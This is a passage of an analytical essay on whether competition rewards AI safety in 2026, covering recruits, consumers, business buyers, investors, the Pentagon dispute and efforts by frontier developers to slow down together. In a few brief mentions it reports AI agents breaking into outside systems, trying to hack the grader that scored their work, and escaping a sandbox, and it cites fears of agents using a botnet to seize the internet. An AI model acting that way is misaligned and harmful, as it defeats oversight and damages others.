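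Public evidence may also understate the effect. If an AI company responded to competition as English hospitals may have done in the 1990s, it would keep publishing its framework and test results but cut back on work that outsiders can't see, such as guarding its model weights or testing a model before its own staff start using it.

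## What customers, staff, investors and governments reward

Companies have a commercial reason to outdo one another on safety only if somebody rewards them for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks hiring provides this reward. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

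Amodei doesn't claim that this ends the race to the bottom, which he calls "very real". He also admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he has an interest in this account, because it helps to justify Anthropic's decision to build frontier models at all. He also names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them.

### Recruits and staff

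Staff are well placed to reward safety, because they see work that customers never see and because good researchers are scarce. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it first sold shares to the public, gives some idea of how much staff are worth to the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts revenue at more than $6.6 million a year for each of about 5,300 employees. That is an average, and one more recruit would bring in much less. Still, a company that loses ten good candidates for the same reason will want to find out why.

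In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz worries that some candidates cite a practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic because they want to fit in there, which misleads other companies about how much recruits care about it. A company that believes them will still copy the practice at first, but the pressure to do so would fade if the company found it could win the same people with a higher salary.

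Amodei's mechanism also works only as long as the companies want the same people, and recruits may sort themselves by how much they care about safety. If the researchers who care most all go to Anthropic, its rivals can hire from the rest and will have fewer employees who object to a hasty release.

One employee's story supports Amodei's account in part. The State of AI, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, as Amodei would predict, and later resigned. He told the Journal that the safety work there was sincere but that competition made it hard to protect.

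### Consumers, a refusal and a scandal

In February 2026 consumers had an unusual chance to reward a company for refusing business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the government announced that it would drop Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

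*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) measured the reaction with data from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. The table shows day-over-day changes in the United States.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | +51% | −13% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | +8% | −5% |

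Almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday, and Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store. Claude's in-app subscription revenue also rose by at least 25% on each of the first two days, so some protesters were also paying for Claude. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be more compatible than critics had assumed.

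The surge was small relative to ChatGPT's audience. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience by taking users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its users. ChatGPT's American daily users were only 2% below their level of a week earlier, which suggests that part of the drop on Saturday and Sunday was a normal weekend dip. Claude had also been rising for weeks. It ranked 124th in the store on 28 January and made most of the climb to first place before 22 February.

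It is hard to say what the new users were rewarding. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had agreed with OpenAI to red lines similar to Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's public quarrel with the government set the two companies apart more than their terms did. President Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some people may have downloaded Claude to annoy him, or because they first heard of it that week. Lee's figures stop after a few days, so they don't show how many of the new users stayed.

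A scandal at xAI is an example of the opposite case, in which a developer is publicly careless. In July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that xAI deleted the messages and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. But over a year that included the scandal, Grok's share of the market for chatbot apps rose from 1.6% to 15.2%, Fortune (2026) reported. It might have risen faster without the scandal, and some users probably wanted a chatbot with fewer filters. Given that growth, xAI's managers would have had little reason to conclude that the weaker filters had driven customers away.

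### What business customers choose

Businesses compare products more carefully than people who download an app. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April 2026, for the first time, more businesses paid Anthropic (34.4%) than OpenAI (32.3%), according to data from the expense-management company Ramp. The data don't include the reasons for the payments, so they can't show whether Anthropic's reputation for safety contributed.

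The worries of people close to these sales are more informative. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* lists three threats that Ramp's lead economist saw to Anthropic's position, none of them about safety: customers were running up large bills when cheaper models would have been enough, service had got worse because Anthropic was short of computing power, and costs for images had tripled.

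Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, evidently thought that business customers had left for a more useful product. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) quotes her telling staff that Anthropic's gains were a "wake-up call" and that the company had to "nail productivity". In a race to the top, a company that loses customers should instead copy the safety practice it thinks drew them away.

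Customers care about some kinds of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 respondents in which buyers' main concerns about AI were reliability, privacy and security. These are matters of private safety, since the buyer suffers if the model invents a figure or leaks a file. But concerns reported in a survey may not change what a company buys. Few buyers have had a failure to learn from. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, only 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024.

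The spread of Chinese models is stronger evidence, because it shows what companies do when a cheaper product comes from a developer with weaker safety practices. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The chairs want to keep such models out of federal contracts, so they had a reason to overstate the trend.

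All three Chinese developers in the *AI Safety Index* received an F for risk assessment, but their American customers may still be choosing sensibly. A travel company has no use for a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer. The Chinese model may be safer for that company even if a rival developer has spent far more on protecting the public.

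### Investors

A prospectus is a better guide to a company's thinking than an essay by its chief executive, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also disclosed there that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month, and warned that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors.

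Such a warning shows only that a cost is possible. The finance professor Jay Ritter observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of. The prospectus also warns about too little safety. Anthropic could face accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation if models improved faster than its safeguards. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm the whole industry, much as Bhopal harmed other chemical companies.

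Investors therefore have reason to want some safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch for failures that could lead to lawsuits or make business customers lose trust, and to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. An investor who follows this advice will favor precautions that protect the company's revenue but question any that delay it.

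Anthropic's cloud computing contracts make it costly to postpone revenue. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while its revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Revenue was growing fast, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, and Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. A delay of a few weeks would therefore not endanger it, but a delay of a year might. Shareholders could not simply order Anthropic to hurry, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, but with bills this large the company has its own reasons to keep growing.

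Investors did not punish Anthropic enough to matter when it weakened its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an article in the newsletter itbb, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the month in which it dropped its commitment to pause. By its stock market debut on 19 November, its valuation had reached about $1.5 trillion. Investors may still not have welcomed the change, since revenue grew so quickly in those months that it would have hidden any modest effect of the policy.

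The share price on 30 November looks at first like a cleaner test. That day Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and the shares rose by about 7%. Somebody might conclude that investors reward restraint, or at least that they don't mind it. There are several reasons not to:

- Anthropic was joining the MSCI stock indexes at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds which track an index must buy the shares of any company added to it.
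- These purchases were large. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, cites an estimate that funds tracking the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month, when Anthropic had sold about $81 billion of them in its public offering.
- The prospectus had told investors about a training delay five weeks earlier, so at least part of the announcement was old news.
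- The price was already jumping around. It had fallen below the offer price after the debut and then recovered, as The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* reported.

The index funds may not explain the whole rise. Traders had known about the MSCI decision for more than a week and could have bought early, and SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100. One day's trading in one company's shares isn't enough to separate these influences. A useful test would look at several delays announced on days with little other news, and compare the share price movements with those of similar shares.

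### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon was an unusual buyer because the disputed safeguard would have restrained the Pentagon itself, and it did much more than cancel an order. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's technology a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

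Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under two different laws. In August a federal court in California set aside one designation, because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced the limits in its contract in good faith. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Under that law a company is a risk if it might "manipulate" how its product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualifies. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

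The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says the ruling may affect other American suppliers whose usage limits conflict with what the government wants. A developer considering such limits must now allow for losing military customers and perhaps the contractors who serve them. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products altogether because it is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting program that uses Claude.

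Anthropic could absorb the direct loss. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of the $30 billion a year it was earning by April, and the appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The same refusal would have done much more financial damage to a smaller developer that depended on defense work.

The government wanted stronger protection against some dangers and fewer restrictions on its own use of AI, and it rewarded a supplier that left both decisions to officials. OpenAI reportedly got similar red lines into its own agreement, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that could enforce them through the model. The appeals court also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over the contract, not over its public statements about safety. The same government had briefly forced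 Claude Fable 5 offline in June, so it did not oppose caution in general.

### What outsiders can compare

Customers and recruits who want to reward public safety need to know which developers provide it, and the AI Index shows how hard that is to find out. It lists the results that developers published for seven well-known models of late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine tests of capability and nine of safety and responsibility. Out of 63 possible results in each group, developers reported 36 for capability and 5 for safety. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the safety tests.

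Stanford's researchers point out that developers test for safety internally. But developers rarely publish the results on a common set of tests, so nobody can compare models on safety as they can on mathematics or coding. Some of this is unavoidable, because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. Developers have less excuse when it comes to resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which means much the same thing for every model. Independent evaluators don't make up for this, because most also concentrate on capability.

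Developers are also telling outsiders less. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Some safety scores can also reassure buyers too much. On the AILuminate safety test, several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. A company that buys a model for its own well-behaved staff may reasonably look only at the score for normal use, but the public depends on how well the model resists jailbreaks, because criminals use them.

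Outsiders can compare models much better on how often they invent facts. In one test of 26 leading models, rates of false answers ranged from 22% to 94%. A version of Grok had the lowest rate, although its developer, xAI, received an F in the *AI Safety Index*. So a developer can do very well at reducing an error that customers notice while doing badly at managing risks to everyone else.

### Which safety pays

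Customers reward private safety, most reliably the parts they can measure. A developer that reduces false answers or protects its clients' files can expect to sell more, whether or not it cares about the public. This is what one would expect if a company's care depends on how much of the loss it bears.

Companies also get some reward for protecting the public, when they do it through a practice that a recruit can name in a sentence or a refusal that makes the news. There is little evidence that this reward lasts, and the reward favors gestures. Anthropic gained a rush of new users within two days of its refusal to the Pentagon. Its delay of Mythos brought no comparable gain, though it probably did more for the security of ordinary people's computers.

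Precautions are rewarded least when they take time, when only insiders can see them, or when they stop a paying customer from doing something. Protecting a model's weights from theft is a partial exception, because theft would deprive the developer of its own property as well as put the public at risk, and Anthropic gave protection against theft as a reason for the training delay in its prospectus. Developers have no similar self-interest in testing a model carefully before their own staff use it. If developers published comparable results for dangerous abilities and resistance to jailbreaks, as they do for coding, then recruits, journalists and some customers could reward the developers that did better. Publication would help much less when a developer needs three more months to finish the tests, because its customers can buy a rival's model in the meantime.

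## The attempt of 2026 to slow down together

A developer that wants three more months for testing can't expect its customers to wait, so it needs its rivals to take longer too. In the second half of 2026, people at several frontier developers tried to arrange this. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some training, and both were still asking the rest of the industry to accept common limits.

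### A statement, an attack and a pause

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but does not ask the signatories' employers to slow down.

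Some of the signatories help set the pace of AI development. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. In game theory, this means a fact that everybody knows, and that everybody knows the others know. In a stag hunt, a hunter who wants to stay at his post may still leave it because he isn't sure the others will stay. After July, a researcher at Google could be sure that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic shared the same worry, although the statement didn't commit any of the signatories' companies to anything.

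The attack on Hugging Face was a real example of this worry. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems and also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller ones continued. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early findings that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety framework requires strong safeguards at that level even during development, so the company was more or less following its own existing rule. *OpenAI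 Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

In the second week of September, Altman told a company meeting that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, though some of them might refuse. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported the meeting and quoted Pachocki, who hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards. Amodei's main rival was therefore already considering a joint slowdown when Amodei proposed one on 12 September.

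### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for signs of dangerous behavior to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes the risk would fall a great deal if a slowdown gave developers another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment.

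Amodei doesn't discuss a drawback of waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint is easier to establish early, before capabilities get far ahead of safety. If a developer waits until its models are dangerous enough to learn from, its rivals may by then be less willing to stop.

Two developments persuaded him. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

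His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organization such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei's precedent is the banking supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
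2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. It couldn't take the other steps alone, and Amodei admitted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help.

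Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, which required little of them because the plan did not yet contain a limit that they would have had to observe. OpenAI did stop again that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate an AI system. OpenAI described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". Both of its pauses followed accidents that a developer could survive but that were too serious to ignore, so they are weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

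### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to four layers of protection:

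- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

None of these layers limits how fast a company may go. At the same event, Trump described the contest with China as having "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, which nearly defines a race. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

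The accord goes further than the chemical industry's Responsible Care did at first, because the companies promised to have an outsider check their work. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties, and no rule about who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. If the companies choose them, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense later.

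### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and OpenAI published a proposal of its own. Amodei had turned his plan into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in full:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
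2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, or even its training and use inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, as Anthropic has done voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
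5. **Pacing.** The government could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Amodei wants a federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the law, whereas Dean Ball's scheme would shield participating companies from some lawsuits.

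The waiting period is meant to solve a problem of definition. Developers have used AI for years for small jobs such as filtering data, and nobody wants to ban that. But a model might also build its successor without human involvement, and the successor might do the same. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. There is no obvious place to draw a line between these extremes, but a regulator can check whether 60 days have passed. The regulator would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research counts as improving capabilities.

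In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want developers to agree on a limit to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

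OpenAI suggests measuring progress toward the limits by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. At each word, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities. If four successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the inverses would be 2, 4, 8 and 4. Their product is 256, and its fourth root is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

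Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but developers would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Much of an agent's skill comes from the reinforcement learning that follows, the stage OpenAI paused in August. A developer might therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its agents much better at breaking into computers.

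The two proposals are compatible because Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly a developer can advance and OpenAI's thresholds limit how far. Amodei's is much more specific about enforcement, which he would assign to the government. Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

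Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the government officials who could shut it down. Amodei does ask for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather have the government make those judgments than have companies judge their own projects.

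### What the developers did

Proposals are easier to make than delays. These are the main steps that the two companies took:

| When | Company | Step | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on models due for release, and the largest planned run on hold | Smaller training runs and tests |
| September | OpenAI | A pause in training and testing its most capable models | Sales of existing models |
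| October | Anthropic | An agreement to let METR assess its models and safety practices | Research and releases |
| November to January | Anthropic | At least six weeks' delay in pretraining its next model | Small-scale research |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones | Use of the new model for safety and security work |

The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and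 related work in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models.

Amodei said the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems an intruder could have exploited. But pacing is meant to give safety work time to catch up, so repairs made during a delay count in favor of pacing even if the delay hardly slows the growth of capabilities.

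Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model that fall. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Neon third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The name Astra had first come up in connection with OpenAI's August pause.

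The slowdown may have been sincere despite these releases. Developers had probably trained most of these models before or soon after Amodei's first essay, and several releases in quick succession may be versions of one underlying system. Amodei had also said that pacing does not mean stopping technical progress. Still, although the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace in September, Google's customers had four new models to choose from by mid-November, and a rival watching from outside would have seen no reason to slow down.

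On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff.

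### How much time the steps buy

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

By contrast, the model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic's staff find better training methods in December, the run that starts in January will use them and produce a better model than a November run would have.

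If Lifland is right, the delay can't have reduced Anthropic's research lead much either, because the research that continues during the delay both protects the lead and brings the danger closer. Anthropic may still lose sales if a product arrives six weeks late. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although purchases by index funds make the rise hard to interpret.

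The 14-day wait has little effect while AI is a modest help to research and a larger one as AI takes over the work, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow development. Anthropic's researchers continue to work with the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven days.

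Lifland's group estimates that if the leading developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

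Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses it. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because research with the older models continues during each wait.

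Both critics would prefer to stop. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong.

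### Who can check, and who decides

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay. The 14-day rule, which forbids capabilities research but allows safety research, is harder to check because Anthropic itself draws the line between the two, and the same experiment can easily serve both.

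The embedded evaluators are the best answer to this objection. METR has published an unwelcome fact about Anthropic's speed that outsiders could not have measured, and it could also confirm when a training run started if Anthropic let it publish the date. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment to embedded evaluators, but that neither company gives them quite the access an employee has, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a common pace only if each finds out soon enough when the other breaks it, and evaluators who can't see the most secret projects may miss the ones that matter for pacing.

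Anthropic also decides when its delay ends. It has published no test that the security work must pass by January, and the people deciding whether to extend the delay would lose revenue by doing so. Tech Trenches contrasts the delay with an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, so one reckless competitor could have kept it from taking effect. The new delay takes effect whatever rivals do, but that also keeps it short, since a company that pauses alone falls behind.

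Amodei agrees that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, and his second and fifth principles would give the decision to a government agency. Until there is such a law, the objection stands. Mowshowitz worries that even under such a law, a reluctant company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the rules and revealed very little.

### The Chinese developers

An American law or agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the Chinese companies kept their pace, a full six-week slowdown by all the American companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The American companies could do this only once or twice without giving up too much of it.

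The lead seems much less likely to cover the slowdown of an extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even if the American companies used up their whole lead, they would gain at most 12 months, or perhaps a little more because a slower leader leaves its followers less to copy, as in Gan's model of two countries. Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by tightening controls on exports to China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers.

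Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead would allow. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei included global coordination in his plan but devoted much less of his second essay to it. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help after an accident, but it would not give Chinese companies a reason to delay training runs.

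American developers fear China a little as they would a domestic rival that never slows down. Competition from China limits how long they can slow down without losing their lead, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't all slow down for the same six weeks instead of one developer at a time.

### What a slower pace would look like

METR's November figure can't show whether the slowdown worked and is more useful as a baseline. The models METR tested had finished training before Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, and the first model from that run will not appear until 2027.

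A single delay would be very hard to detect against the trend. If capabilities arrived six weeks late, time horizons on any given day would be about 23% below the trend. If the delay were two or three days, as Lifland estimates, they would be less than 2% below it, and no existing test is precise enough to detect that.

A lasting change of pace would be easier to detect, but detecting it would still take time. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 4.8, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 64 hours after six months instead of 86. Researchers could easily mistake a gap of that size for a quirk of the tests, especially as METR says the capabilities are getting harder to measure. After a year, the horizon would be about 150 hours instead of 270, a difference much harder to dismiss.

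Even then, a slower trend might have another cause, such as a shortage of computing power. The most informative comparison would be between developers that delay and developers that don't. If Anthropic's models fell behind the earlier trend in 2027 while Google's stayed on it, the delays would be a likely reason that Anthropic slowed and lost its lead. If both companies slowed, the cause could be an agreement, a new rule or something else that affected the whole industry.

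Developers could provide better evidence much sooner by publishing when each large training run starts and ends, how long each new model waits before it helps with research, and how much of their computing power goes to improving capabilities. METR could also repeat its study inside Anthropic and run it at Google and OpenAI. Because pacing concerns the gap between capability and safety, somebody would have to measure safety too, for example by counting how often agents escape from their test environments per million hours of work. If that rate kept rising while developers announced delays, the delays would be too short.

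## Whether rivals may agree to slow down, and who gains

A developer may slow down on its own for any reason. If it slows down because a rival has promised to do the same, both may be breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. This can be true even if the companies want safer models rather than higher profits, because an agreement to delay a product leaves customers with less choice either way.

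### What the law forbids

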